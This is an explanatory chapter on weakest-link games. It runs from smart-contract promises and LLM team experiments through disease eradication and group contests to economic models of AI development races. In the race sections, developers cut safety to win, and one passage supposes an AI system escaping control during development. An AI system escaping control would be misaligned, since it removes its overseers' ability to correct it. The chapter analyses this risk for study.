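A binding promise can also be conditional. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study promises, which they call reaction functions, that specify what a member will do for every combination of choices by the others. Members could make these promises binding with a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that nobody can alter once it is running. Each member would deposit money, and the program would find a set of investments consistent with all the promises, make the payments and return what was left.

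For weakest-link games, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend promising to match the smallest investment among the others. This promise carries no risk, because a member who makes it invests nothing if anyone else invests nothing. If the others adopt some common rule, a member who makes this promise always does at least as well as by following that rule. They prove that no other promise has this property while also treating alike any situations that would give the member the same payoff.

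A stronger result holds when coordination pays only slightly more than it costs. As long as the others promise never to do less when somebody else does more, no promise does better than a promise to match the minimum. With the seven effort levels of the 1990 experiment, this holds only if a unit of the joint result is worth less than 1.2 times the cost of a unit of effort. In the experiment it was worth twice the cost, so the stronger result does not apply there.

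However, if everybody promises to match the smallest investment among the others, any common level is consistent with the promises, including zero. The model avoids the low outcomes by assuming that each player judges a set of promises by the consistent outcome he likes best. A real contract would need a rule for choosing the highest consistent level, for example by starting everybody at the maximum and reducing their investments until they fit the promises. This rule would provide much of the coordination.

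Matching promises also can't raise the minimum above the lowest ideal among the members. A member whose ideal is 2 would promise to match the others only up to 2, and the others' promises would then bring them down to 2 as well. Also, although a program can transfer a deposit, it can't verify that a laboratory has been careful.

### Teams of language models

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 language models on six economic games, including a weakest-link game. In that game, ten players running on the same model each chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds. Each player received twice the group's smallest effort, minus its own effort.

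The potential favours an effort of zero in this game, and Kumar and colleagues put the usual human average at 3 to 4. The language models came close to the best outcome 64 per cent of the time, far more often than in the games about shared resources and public goods. This is probably partly because players running on the same model tend to reason alike, so their choices are not independent. Teams that mix models might do worse, especially if one model is prone to low effort.

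The researchers then used the same models for joint scientific work. Four small teams of agents, working in sequence and drawing on a shared budget, analysed data and wrote a report. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and quality. Completeness measured how many of the seven required sections the report included. Quality depended on features such as specific numbers and statistical tests.

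| Measure of the report | Change in score for a model with higher weakest-link effort (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.019 |
| Quality | −0.039 |
| Completeness | −0.096 |

For the weakest-link game, the estimates link effective coordination only to a small gain in report accuracy, although the paper's abstract links effective coordination in the games to better reports on all three measures. Behaviour in another game, in which players drew on a shared pool to improve their own work, predicted report quality more consistently. Models that took more from the pool wrote worse reports on every measure.

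All these estimates compare different models, so they do not show that making a model more cooperative would make its reports more accurate. The reporting task may also be far from a weakest-link game, because a team could ask an earlier team to redo poor work. And agents that put more effort into each stage may have used up the shared budget before the report was complete.

### Paying the slowest state

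States with different ideal efforts need more than confidence in one another to raise the minimum. Suppose the three members with ideal efforts of 2, 4 and 6 are states. As before, moving from a common effort of 2 to one of 4 lowers the slowest state's payoff by 2 and raises the others' combined payoff by 8. If the others pay the slowest state more than 2 and less than 8, both sides are better off.

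The payment has to depend on the slowest state's effort, because a state given the money in advance would still prefer an effort of 2. If the others pay it 2 for each unit of effort above 2, its third and fourth units are each worth 4 to it, including the payment, and cost it 2.5 and 3.5, so it raises its effort to 4. The others pay 4 in total and are still 4 better off between them.

They also have to agree on who pays. Caparrós and Finus ask whether any member of an agreement would do better by leaving while the rest carried on. The table applies this test to an agreement among all three states.

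| State's ideal effort | Payoff inside at a common effort of 4, before payments | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 13.5 |

If the middle state leaves, the best joint effort for the other two is still 4, so the middle state gets 8 either way and will not pay anything. If the keenest state leaves, the other two choose an effort of only 3 and its payoff falls to 13.5, so it will pay up to 2.5 to keep the agreement. The slowest state needs at least 2 to stay. An agreement is therefore possible only if the keenest state alone pays it between 2 and 2.5, a much narrower range than one would expect from the group's total gains. Still, Caparrós and Finus find that differences between members can help once payments are possible, because a state with a great deal to gain may be willing to pay for the others.

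### Money or help in kind

The keener state can also do some of the slowest state's work itself. Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler compared the two kinds of help in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002). In a simple case, the two can have exactly the same effect.

Suppose each country's payoff is the income it keeps multiplied by the height of the lower dyke. A poor country with an income of 4 builds to 2, and a rich one with an income of 12 has no reason to build higher. Their payoffs are 4 and 20. If the rich country gives the poor one 2 of its income, the poor country spends half of it on its dyke and builds to 3. The rich country builds to 3 as well, and the payoffs rise to 9 and 21.

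The rich country could instead add 2 units to its neighbour's dyke, which would then reach 4 if the poor country still built 2 units itself. But the poor country now does better by building only 1 and keeping the income. The dyke again reaches 3, and both countries get the same payoffs as before.

Help in kind is better if the donor can do the work more cheaply than the recipient. If a sum of 2 pays for 4 units of dyke when the donor builds it, the neighbour's dyke reaches 4 even if the neighbour stops building. Money is better if the recipient has cheaper labour or knows the coast better. A donor may still prefer to help in kind because it can see what it has built, whereas the recipient could spend money on something else.

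### The least ambitious party

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described a similar limit on treaties in his 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious programme", if a measure needs the agreement of every important party and each party judges it only on its merits, they will agree to no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. For the three states in the example, that is an effort of 2.

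Underdal's limit comes from how states make decisions, so it can appear even where the task isn't weakest-link. For example, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, so two willing countries can achieve something without a third. But if they insist on a common target that all three must approve, the third can hold them back. They could avoid this by going ahead without the third or by letting each country accept a different target. In a true weakest-link problem, going ahead without the least enthusiastic country achieves nothing, so the willing countries have to change what that country gains or loses.

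The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, raised the minimum by giving countries reasons to join beyond their own concern about the ozone layer. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a fund that the parties set up a few years later helped developing countries with the costs of compliance.

### Smallpox and polio

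Eradicating a disease means ending its transmission everywhere, so that every country can stop vaccinating against it. If the disease still circulates in even one country, all the others may have to keep vaccinating. Only the benefit of being able to stop depends on the minimum effort. Vaccination protects a country's own people in the meantime, so effort above the minimum is still useful, whereas in the laboratory game it would be wasted.

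The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967. Ethiopia was one of the last countries to start, in 1971. Smallpox there was relatively mild and malaria was a more urgent problem, so Ethiopia had less to gain than many other countries. Rich countries that had already eliminated smallpox were still paying for vaccination and border checks, which gave them a reason to help. The Soviet Union and the United States donated large amounts of vaccine, and foreign specialists worked alongside local staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two thirds of that.

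Polio has been harder to eradicate. When the global campaign began in 1988, the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year in more than 125 countries. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have since disappeared. At the start of 2026, the third was still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together reported 99 cases in 2024 and a few dozen in 2025. As long as the virus survives there, it can spread to countries that have eliminated it. A strain from Pakistan paralysed a child in Malawi in 2021, more than a year after Africa had been certified free of wild polio, and further cases followed in Mozambique.

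Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox was, partly because most people with polio have no symptoms. Smallpox usually caused a visible rash, so health workers could find infected people and vaccinate everyone nearby. Polio vaccination teams can't rely on symptoms, and each child needs several doses, so they have to reach nearly every child again and again.

Foreign money can pay for polio vaccines and vaccinators, but it cannot ensure that people accept vaccination or that vaccinators can reach them. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine was unsafe, and the virus spread from there to countries that had been free of it. In Pakistan, militants have killed vaccinators and the police who guard them. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have restricted door-to-door vaccination. The obstacle in these cases was distrust or armed conflict,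 and a larger payment to the government might not remove it.

Countries also have to coordinate when they stop using the oral polio vaccine. It contains a weakened live virus, which can spread among unvaccinated people and occasionally regain its ability to paralyse. A country that went on using it after its neighbours had stopped would put their children at risk. In April and May 2016, about 155 countries and territories removed the type 2 strain from their oral vaccine within a few weeks of one another. The timing went almost exactly to plan, but type 2 vaccine-derived virus was still circulating in some places, and it spread among children who were no longer being vaccinated against it. The outbreaks that followed have paralysed thousands of children.

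## Races between teams

In team pursuit speed skating, each team's time is that of its last skater, and the fastest team wins. A company racing a rival to market faces a similar contest if its launch has to wait for its slowest internal team. Economists call such events group contests. The smallest effort within each team sets its performance, and the team with the larger minimum is more likely to win.

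### The odds of winning

Suppose two teams, A and B, compete for a prize worth 60 to every member of the winning team. All members pay for their own effort, win or lose. Economists often assume that a team's chance of winning equals its share of the two minimums:

chance that A wins = A's minimum ÷ (A's minimum + B's minimum).

If both minimums are zero, each team has an even chance.

When everyone in both teams chooses 8, each member expects 30 from the prize minus 8 for effort, or 22. If one member of team A goes up to 9 alone, he puts in 1 more without changing the odds. If he drops to 7, his team's chance of winning falls from 50 to 47 per cent and he expects only 21, so he stays at 8. Like a dyke owner, he can't free-ride, because his teammates can't make up for the effort he withholds.

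Any effort from 0 to 15 (a quarter of the prize) is an equilibrium if every member of both teams chooses it. Above 15, a member gains by cutting back. The two teams can also choose different efforts in equilibrium, such as 8 in one team and 12 in the other.

Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, found many equilibria of this kind but only one that is coalition-proof, meaning that no set of teammates could gain by changing their efforts together. If both teams are at 8, each member of team A could expect 24 instead of 22 if they all moved to 14. Neither team can gain this way only when both are at 15. Each member then expects 15, compared with 30 if nobody in either team made any effort, so better coordination within teams can leave everyone worse off.

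### The least keen member

The member who values the prize least limits the team's effort. Suppose each team has one member who values the prize at 60 and another who values it at 100. The member who values it at 60 would cut back from any common effort level above 15, so the highest equilibrium is still 15. If both members of both teams valued the prize at 100, the highest equilibrium would be 25.

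Lee had first studied this contest in a dissertation, *Three Essays on Economic Agents' Incentives and Decision Making* (2009), and also examined there whether the keenest member has a reason to reward the others for working harder. In this example, the keener member does. If team A moves from 15 to 16 while team B stays at 15, team A's keener member gains about 0.6 and the other loses about 0.03, so a tiny payment is enough to persuade the other member. But the keener member of team B can do the same. If both teams move to 16, the odds are even again and every member is worse off by 1 because of the extra effort.

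### When the faster team always wins

Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan (2015), in *The Max-Min Group Contest*, remove chance from the contest, so the team with the higher minimum effort always wins, and a tie gives each team an even chance. Economists call this type of contest an all-pay auction because the losers pay for their efforts too.

Suppose all members of both teams value the prize at 60 and choose an effort of 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a net gain of 10. Two individuals racing each other would not stay at this level, because either could go slightly faster and be sure of winning. A team member can't do that alone, because his team is only as fast as its slowest member. If he slows down, his team loses, so he would do best to make no effort at all, which would leave him with 0 instead of 10. Both teams are therefore in equilibrium at 20, and at any other shared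 level up to 30, where each member's effort equals his expected winnings of half the prize.

With more teams, the limit on effort is the lowest valuation among all members of the competing teams, divided by the number of those teams. In one example, the lowest valuations of the prize in three teams are 1, 2 and 2. If all three teams compete, none can sustain an effort above one third, but if the first team stays out, the other two can sustain an effort of 1. A single member who places a low value on the prize can therefore limit the effort of rival teams as well as his own.

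In other equilibria, members choose their efforts at random, and a larger team can be at a disadvantage. If a team of two faces a team of three and everyone values the prize equally, there is an equilibrium in which each member of the larger team makes no effort a third of the time. At least one of the three therefore makes no effort about 70 per cent of the time, which leaves the team with a minimum effort of zero.

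### Teams judged by their best member

Some team contests depend on the best performance instead. In fourball golf, the better of two partners' scores counts for the pair. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, prove that at most one member of each team makes any effort under this rule. The table compares the two rules for teams whose members value the prize at 60 and 100, when the chance of winning depends, as before, on each team's share of effort.

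| Rule and equilibrium | Effort in each team | Expected payoff, member at 60 | Expected payoff, member at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, highest equilibrium | 15 by both | 15 | 35 |
| Maximum, keener member works | 25 by one | 30 | 25 |
| Maximum, less keen member works | 15 by one | 15 | 50 |

In the last row, the keener member could take over, but he could then expect at most 37.5, so he prefers to rely on his teammate. In evenly matched teams, this remains an equilibrium until the keener member values the prize about 2.9 times as much as the teammate who works. The result qualifies Olson's view that small members of a group exploit the large ones. A strong country may gain from joining an alliance if a weaker ally does the work.

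The choice of rule also matters to the contest's organiser. Lee and Song (2014), in *Optimal Group Contest*, consider an organiser who cares more about star players than about the rest. A format close to the maximum rule suits this organiser best, because the weaker members leave the work to the stars, who then try harder.

### A defender who must hold every front

In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) apply one of the two rules to a defender, who has to hold every front, and the other to an attacker, who needs to break through on only one. In the basic version, each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the forces there. The table assumes that both sides value victory equally.

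| Number of fronts | Chance that the defender gives up without fighting | Chance that the defender holds every front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 75% | 8% |

With two or more fronts, the defender gains nothing on average, even with the best strategy. The defender is willing to fight every time on n fronts only if it values victory at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does. Clark and Konrad find that even an advantage on every front does not protect the defender if there are enough fronts.

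In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) ran an experiment with 96 students and four targets. The defender's prize was 200 tokens and the attacker's was 40 or 80. Attackers still won 51 per cent of the time with the smaller prize, and 68 per cent with the larger one.

Defenders behaved much as the theory predicts, usually covering all four targets or none. In theory, attackers should have spread their forces over all four targets, since extra force at any one target brings diminishing returns, but more than half the time they attacked one target or none. Perhaps they concentrated their forces because they needed only one success.

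The defenders may also be separate people who each decide how much to do. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, give the example of several firms hiding a price-fixing cartel from the authorities in several countries. One careless firm exposes the whole cartel, and one successful investigation ends it. In equilibrium, a single authority investigates while every firm works to hide the cartel, and the firm with the least at stake limits every firm's effort.

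If the investigating authority values success at 100 and the firm that cares least about secrecy values it at 60, the cartel's chance of escaping detection in its highest equilibrium is 37.5 per cent. If every firm valued secrecy at 100, the chance would be 50 per cent. Chowdhury and Topolyan suggest that a patent race can have the same structure if one company runs several research teams in parallel and its rival relies on specialists who each complete one stage.

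### The experiment on competing groups

In theory, competing with a rival team does not solve the coordination problem inside each team, because any effort level up to a limit is still an equilibrium if all members choose it. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, tested whether competition helps a team reach an equilibrium with higher effort. They recruited students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and divided them into pairs of seven-person teams. The teams played ten rounds without communicating, using the payoff table of the 1990 experiment converted into points.

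In the main version, the team with the higher minimum received the points in the table and the other team received nothing. If the minimums were equal, everyone received half the points in the table. In a milder version, both teams received their full points and each member of the winning team got a bonus of 100. After a tie, every player got a bonus of 50. Two other versions had no competition. In one of them, players were told the other team's minimum after each round. This tested whether the comparison alone would change their behaviour.

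| Version | Number of teams | Average effort, round 1 | Average effort, round 10 | Average minimum, round 1 | Average minimum, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 12 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for the winners | 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| No competition | 6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| No competition, other team's minimum known | 12 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.25 |

The individual choices printed in the appendix give an average final minimum of 3.8 with winner-takes-all competition and 1.7 in the first version without competition. Both figures are somewhat lower than the published averages, but the gap between them is about the same. The individual choices also show how much the teams varied. Seven of the 12 winner-takes-all teams finished with a higher minimum than they had started with, compared with 3 of the 18 teams without competition. In three of the winner-takes-all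 teams, every member chose 7 in the last round, while three others finished with a minimum of 1.

Most of the improvement came after losses. In the winner-takes-all version, a team's minimum rose 51 per cent of the time after a loss and 23 per cent of the time after a win. Members of a losing team get nothing for the round, so a member who expects the other team to repeat its effort risks nothing by trying a higher number. When teams only learned each other's results, a team's minimum rose 20 per cent of the time after it did worse than the other team.

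Winner-takes-all competition also removes the safe choice. An effort of 1 guarantees 70 points without competition, but under winner-takes-all it earns at most 35, from a tie. The bonus version restores the guarantee and had weaker results, with a final minimum effort not significantly higher than that of teams that only learned each other's results. Competition probably worked partly by taking away the reward for caution, which a bonus for the winners does not do.

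Bornstein and colleagues recommend more competition between groups, for example in the funding of European universities. But the players did not necessarily benefit. If two teams in a winner-takes-all competition both reached the top level, each player would receive 65 points, less than the 70 that each could have had at the bottom level without a rival. The higher effort is a gain only if someone, such as an employer or the public, values what the teams produce.

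### Useful effort and wasted effort

In a contest for a fixed prize, effort may produce nothing except a better chance of winning. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, studied such a contest between teams of three, with a prize of 60 for each member of the winning team. The same two teams met for 30 rounds. In some versions, teammates could discuss their choices in a private chat before each round.

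| Who could chat | Average effort | Average team minimum | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 11.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| One team: members who could chat | 14.0 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| One team: members who could not | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Both teams | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

Letting both teams chat more than doubled the minimum effort and roughly halved the players' expected earnings. Their average effort exceeded 15, the highest level the theory allows. Players often used the chat to encourage one another to compete harder.

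Even so, when the experimenters let new teams vote on opening a chat, 65 of 72 players voted in favour, and 68 did so in a second vote ten rounds later. The choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since a team does at least as well with a chat whatever its rival does, but both teams do better if neither has one than if both do. By contrast, an earlier experiment in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) found that communication between rival teams made competition less destructive and raised efficiency.

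Whether a higher minimum helps a team depends on what it is worth apart from winning. Suppose each unit of a team's minimum brings every member a benefit of k, and each unit of effort costs 1. If everyone in two evenly matched teams raises their effort by one unit, the odds stay the same and each member gains k − 1, which is a loss if k is below 1. A unit of the minimum was worth twice its cost in the bonus version of the Barcelona experiment, but had no value apart from winning in the contest for a fixed prize.

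Speeding up can fall into either case. Suppose the slowest team in the earlier three-team company is doing nine months of safety testing, and a rival also plans to launch in nine months. The company can win only by shortening the testing. If the testers find a quicker way to run the same tests, customers get an equally safe product a month earlier. If they skip a month of tests, the launch also comes a month earlier, but the product may be dangerous. The harm may also reach people outside the company, as it can when single developers race with a risky technology.

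## Races in which the least cautious competitor sets the risk

In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. German scientists had a similar worry about their own project. Either project could have caused the catastrophe, however careful the other was.

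Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, builds a model of races with this kind of shared danger and applies it mainly to artificial intelligence. Several competitors each develop a version of the same technology, and all choose at the same time how loosely to restrict it. A looser version is more powerful and more likely to win. But at some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe, F, therefore depends only on the loosest choice, or, put the other way round, on the lowest restraint. Each competitor receives

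payoff = (1 − F) × (chance of winning) × v − F.

Here v is the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1 and losing the race safely is worth 0. If v is 1, a competitor would be indifferent between losing safely and an even chance of victory or catastrophe. If v is 0.5, it would gamble only if victory were at least twice as likely as catastrophe.

The chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, is

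(own looseness)^α ÷ (sum of everyone's looseness^α).

The number α measures how decisive a lead is. At α = 1, a competitor that is twice as loose as its only rival wins two thirds of the time. When α is very large, a competitor with even a slight lead almost always wins.

### Why everyone chooses the same level

Suppose one competitor is more careful than the least careful one. It could loosen its restrictions to that competitor's level without adding to the danger, and it would be more likely to win. So in any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, all the competitors choose the same level of restriction. The argument is close to the one about dykes, where an owner whose dyke is higher than the lowest one pays for height that protects nobody, except that the careful competitor gives up some of its chance of winning instead of money.

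Full recklessness by every competitor is always an equilibrium. If all the others have removed all their restrictions, a competitor that keeps some of its own does not reduce the risk and only makes itself more likely to lose.

More careful levels can also be equilibria, but only if no competitor gains by loosening further. Suppose two competitors, A and B, each have a v of 0.5, α is 1, and the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. Each level in the table is the percentage risk of catastrophe if that level is the loosest chosen.

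| Level chosen by A | Level chosen by B | Chance of catastrophe | A's chance of winning if both survive | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5% | 50% | 0.188 |
| 6 | 5 | 6% | 55% | 0.196 |
| 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 24 | 20 | 24% | 55% | −0.033 |
| 16 | 20 | 20% | 44% | −0.022 |

Every common level from about 9.1 up to full recklessness is an equilibrium, and no lower level is. For example, A loses by moving in either direction from a common level of 20, whereas at a common level of 5 it gains by going to 6.

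A competitor that values winning more has more reason to loosen. If it loosens alone, the chance of catastrophe rises equally for every competitor, but its own gain from being likelier to win is proportional to v, the value it places on winning. If the competitor with the highest v does not want to loosen from a given level, nobody does, so the other competitors' values of v make no difference.

If A's v is still 0.5 but B's is only 0.1, the lowest level of risk that lasts remains 9.1 per cent. Two competitors like B could have held it to 2.3 per cent. B's expected payoff is negative at 9.1 per cent, but tightening its own restrictions would only give A more of the prize. Persuading B to care even less about winning would not lower the risk. The competitor who most wants to win limits what the group can achieve in this race, unlike on the island, where the limit came from the owner who wanted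 least protection.

Polborn assumes that loosening restrictions has no direct cost. If competitors instead had to invest money to advance, a competitor with a much lower v than its rivals might choose to stay behind. Competitors with similar v would still match one another.

### What competition does to Hirshleifer's result

Hirshleifer's claim about underprovision was encouraging because identical members of a weakest-link group all want the same level of provision, which is already an equilibrium. Polborn describes the result as "considerably moderated" when there is a prize to win.

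A and B have equal odds at any common level, so both would do best with no risk, when each could expect a payoff of 0.25. At the best equilibrium, each can expect 0.136. Each can expect −0.5 if both remove every restriction and this creates a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. Mutual reassurance could therefore raise each one's expected payoff from −0.5 to 0.136, but no further, because at a risk below 9.1 per cent each would want to loosen its restrictions even if it were certain that the other would not. Gaining the remaining 0.114 requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for loosening or a smaller prize.

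This remaining gap depends heavily on how decisive a lead is. The table shows the lowest risk that two identical competitors can sustain.

| How decisive a lead is | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| α = 3 | 6.7% | 23% |
| α = 30 | 42% | 75% |

If the least safe technology possible carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, two competitors with a v of 0.1 and an α of 30 would have no equilibrium except full recklessness, even though each minds a catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning. Polborn proves that, for any positive v, full recklessness is the only equilibrium when a lead is decisive enough.

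### Do more competitors mean less recklessness?

Polborn also finds that two competitors are the worst case, and that adding more competitors makes the best equilibrium safer. This is surprising because under the sum rule a larger group usually takes less care of what its members share.

The finding comes from comparing what a competitor gains and loses by loosening its restrictions by 1 per cent. With N competitors at a common level, its chance of winning rises by α × (N − 1)/N² percentage points. That fraction is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, so a small step towards danger achieves less in a larger field. Against this, the competitor has to count the extra chance of a catastrophe, which would cost it 1 plus its expected share of the prize, v/N. A common level can last only if

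α × (N − 1)v / (N(N + v)) ≤ survival elasticity,

where the survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when the loosest competitor loosens by 1 per cent. If risk rises in proportion to looseness and stands at 20 per cent, the elasticity is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The fraction on the left, apart from α, measures the competitive pressure to take risks.

| v | 2 competitors | 3 competitors | 5 competitors | 10 competitors |
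|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.533 | 0.450 |

For v up to 1, the pressure is never higher than it is with two competitors, as Polborn says, but a third competitor lowers it only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.095 when v is 0.5. When v is 10, a third competitor raises the pressure from 0.42 to 0.51, and it returns to the two-competitor level only when there are twelve competitors. A third competitor lowers the pressure only if v is below 1, a fourth only if v is below 5, and a fifth only if v is below 11. The pressure can rise because each competitor in a larger field expects a smaller share of the prize and so has less to lose in a catastrophe.

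Polborn considers a v of 1 or less a mild assumption, since almost anyone would refuse a coin toss between a prize and death. That is reasonable if the catastrophe is human extinction, but less clearly so for the milder catastrophes that Polborn also has in mind, such as a police crackdown on rival gangs that have become too violent. A gang that would be destroyed by losing to its rivals may not fear a crackdown much more than defeat. Companies could be in a similar position if they count only their profits, which are all that a disaster destroys in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race would then lose little more in a disaster.

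The condition also covers only small steps, which matters when a lead is very decisive. With v at 0.1 and α at 30, it implies that ten competitors could hold the risk to 21 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for two. At 21 per cent, however, one of the ten could loosen by a tenth and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent, which is worth the extra danger. The lowest risk at which no competitor would gain from such a large step is about 34 per cent. More competitors still lower the risk in this example, but by much less than the condition suggests. At α = 1, large steps are no more tempting than small ones, so the problem does not arise.

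A larger field may also find it harder to reach its best equilibrium. Suppose v is 0.5, α is 1, and each competitor chooses between the most careful level that can be sustained and full recklessness, which carries a 60 per cent risk. With one rival, care is the better choice if the rival has at least a 12 per cent chance of being careful too. With nine rivals who choose independently, each must have about a 77 per cent chance of being careful. In the best equilibrium, the risk is 4 per cent with ten competitors and 9 per cent with two. Polborn's comparison assumes that small and large fields both reach their best equilibrium, but in laboratory weakest-link games pairs usually did and large groups did not.

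### When only the winner's care counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report published as a journal article in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the others stop. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a careless team that loses does no harm.

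A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which becomes less likely as more teams enter.

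Greater knowledge can increase the risk. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a strong team has room to cut some too.

In this case, adding teams can sometimes make disaster less likely. Suppose each team knows only its own capability and e is 0.5. If μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. If μ is 5, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks when μ is 5, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

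The two models differ in both whose care counts and how the contest works, so the table combines each contest with each risk rule. Payoffs can be matched across the models because v in Polborn's model equals e/(1 − e), where e is enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every competitor in the table has a v of 0.5, which corresponds to an enmity of one third. The table uses an α of 1 for Polborn's contest and a μ of 0.3 for the contest of Armstrong and colleagues, and it shows the safest equilibrium where there are several.

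| Contest | Whose care sets the risk | 2 competitors | 3 competitors | 5 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | 55% | 70% | 82% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The least careful competitor's | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Polborn | The winner's | 14% | 18% | 21% |
| Polborn | The least careful competitor's | 9.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% |

The absolute levels depend on μ and α, so the useful comparison is across each row. Only Polborn's combination becomes safer with more competitors. If only the winner's care counts, the danger grows with the number of competitors in both contests, because a competitor in a crowded race can expect that its own carelessness will usually make no difference. If the least careful competitor sets the risk, its carelessness matters whoever wins. The danger still rises slightly in the contest of Armstrong and colleagues, because a small cut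 in safety improves the odds of winning as much against four rivals as against one. Polborn's result therefore requires both shared risk and a contest in which a small advantage improves the odds less when there are more competitors.

Which competitor's care matters depends on the technology. Only the winner's care may matter if the first success ends the race and an unfinished system is harmless. The least careful competitor is a better guide to the risk if several competitors keep powerful systems in use, or if a system can escape control during development.

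### Dividing an industry among more companies

A year after publishing the first model, Polborn published a second with two other economists and reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings about what the paper calls doom.

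In this model, dividing an industry's fixed resources among more companies increases both total speed and the risk of doom. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed when there are more companies in the market. Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as an extension of the one by Armstrong and colleagues, and the direction of the result is consistent with that description.

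In Polborn's earlier model, the only drawback of restrictions is a weaker position in the race. Here, companies cannot spend the same money on both safety and speed, and each company in a fragmented industry has less money to begin with. The two results do not contradict each other, because the races have different rules and one model adds a competitor while the other splits the same resources among more competitors.

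Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. According to Dziuda, a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. B is in much the same position in the earlier example, where it matches A's looseness although its expected payoff is negative.

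The critical size also determines whether limits on resources help. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, this can reduce the risk of doom, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk. Restricting access to computing power could therefore be a mistake in a concentrated industry and useful in a fragmented one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, credible commitments to go slowly and a cautious public competitor can each improve the outcome in some circumstances.

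### A race experiment with people

Two experiments from 2026 put players into a simplified AI race based on a game from earlier theoretical work. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) used a version in which only the risk-takers lose their benefits if a disaster occurs. They simulated large populations of developers and found less unsafe development when a few developers had many more connections than the rest.

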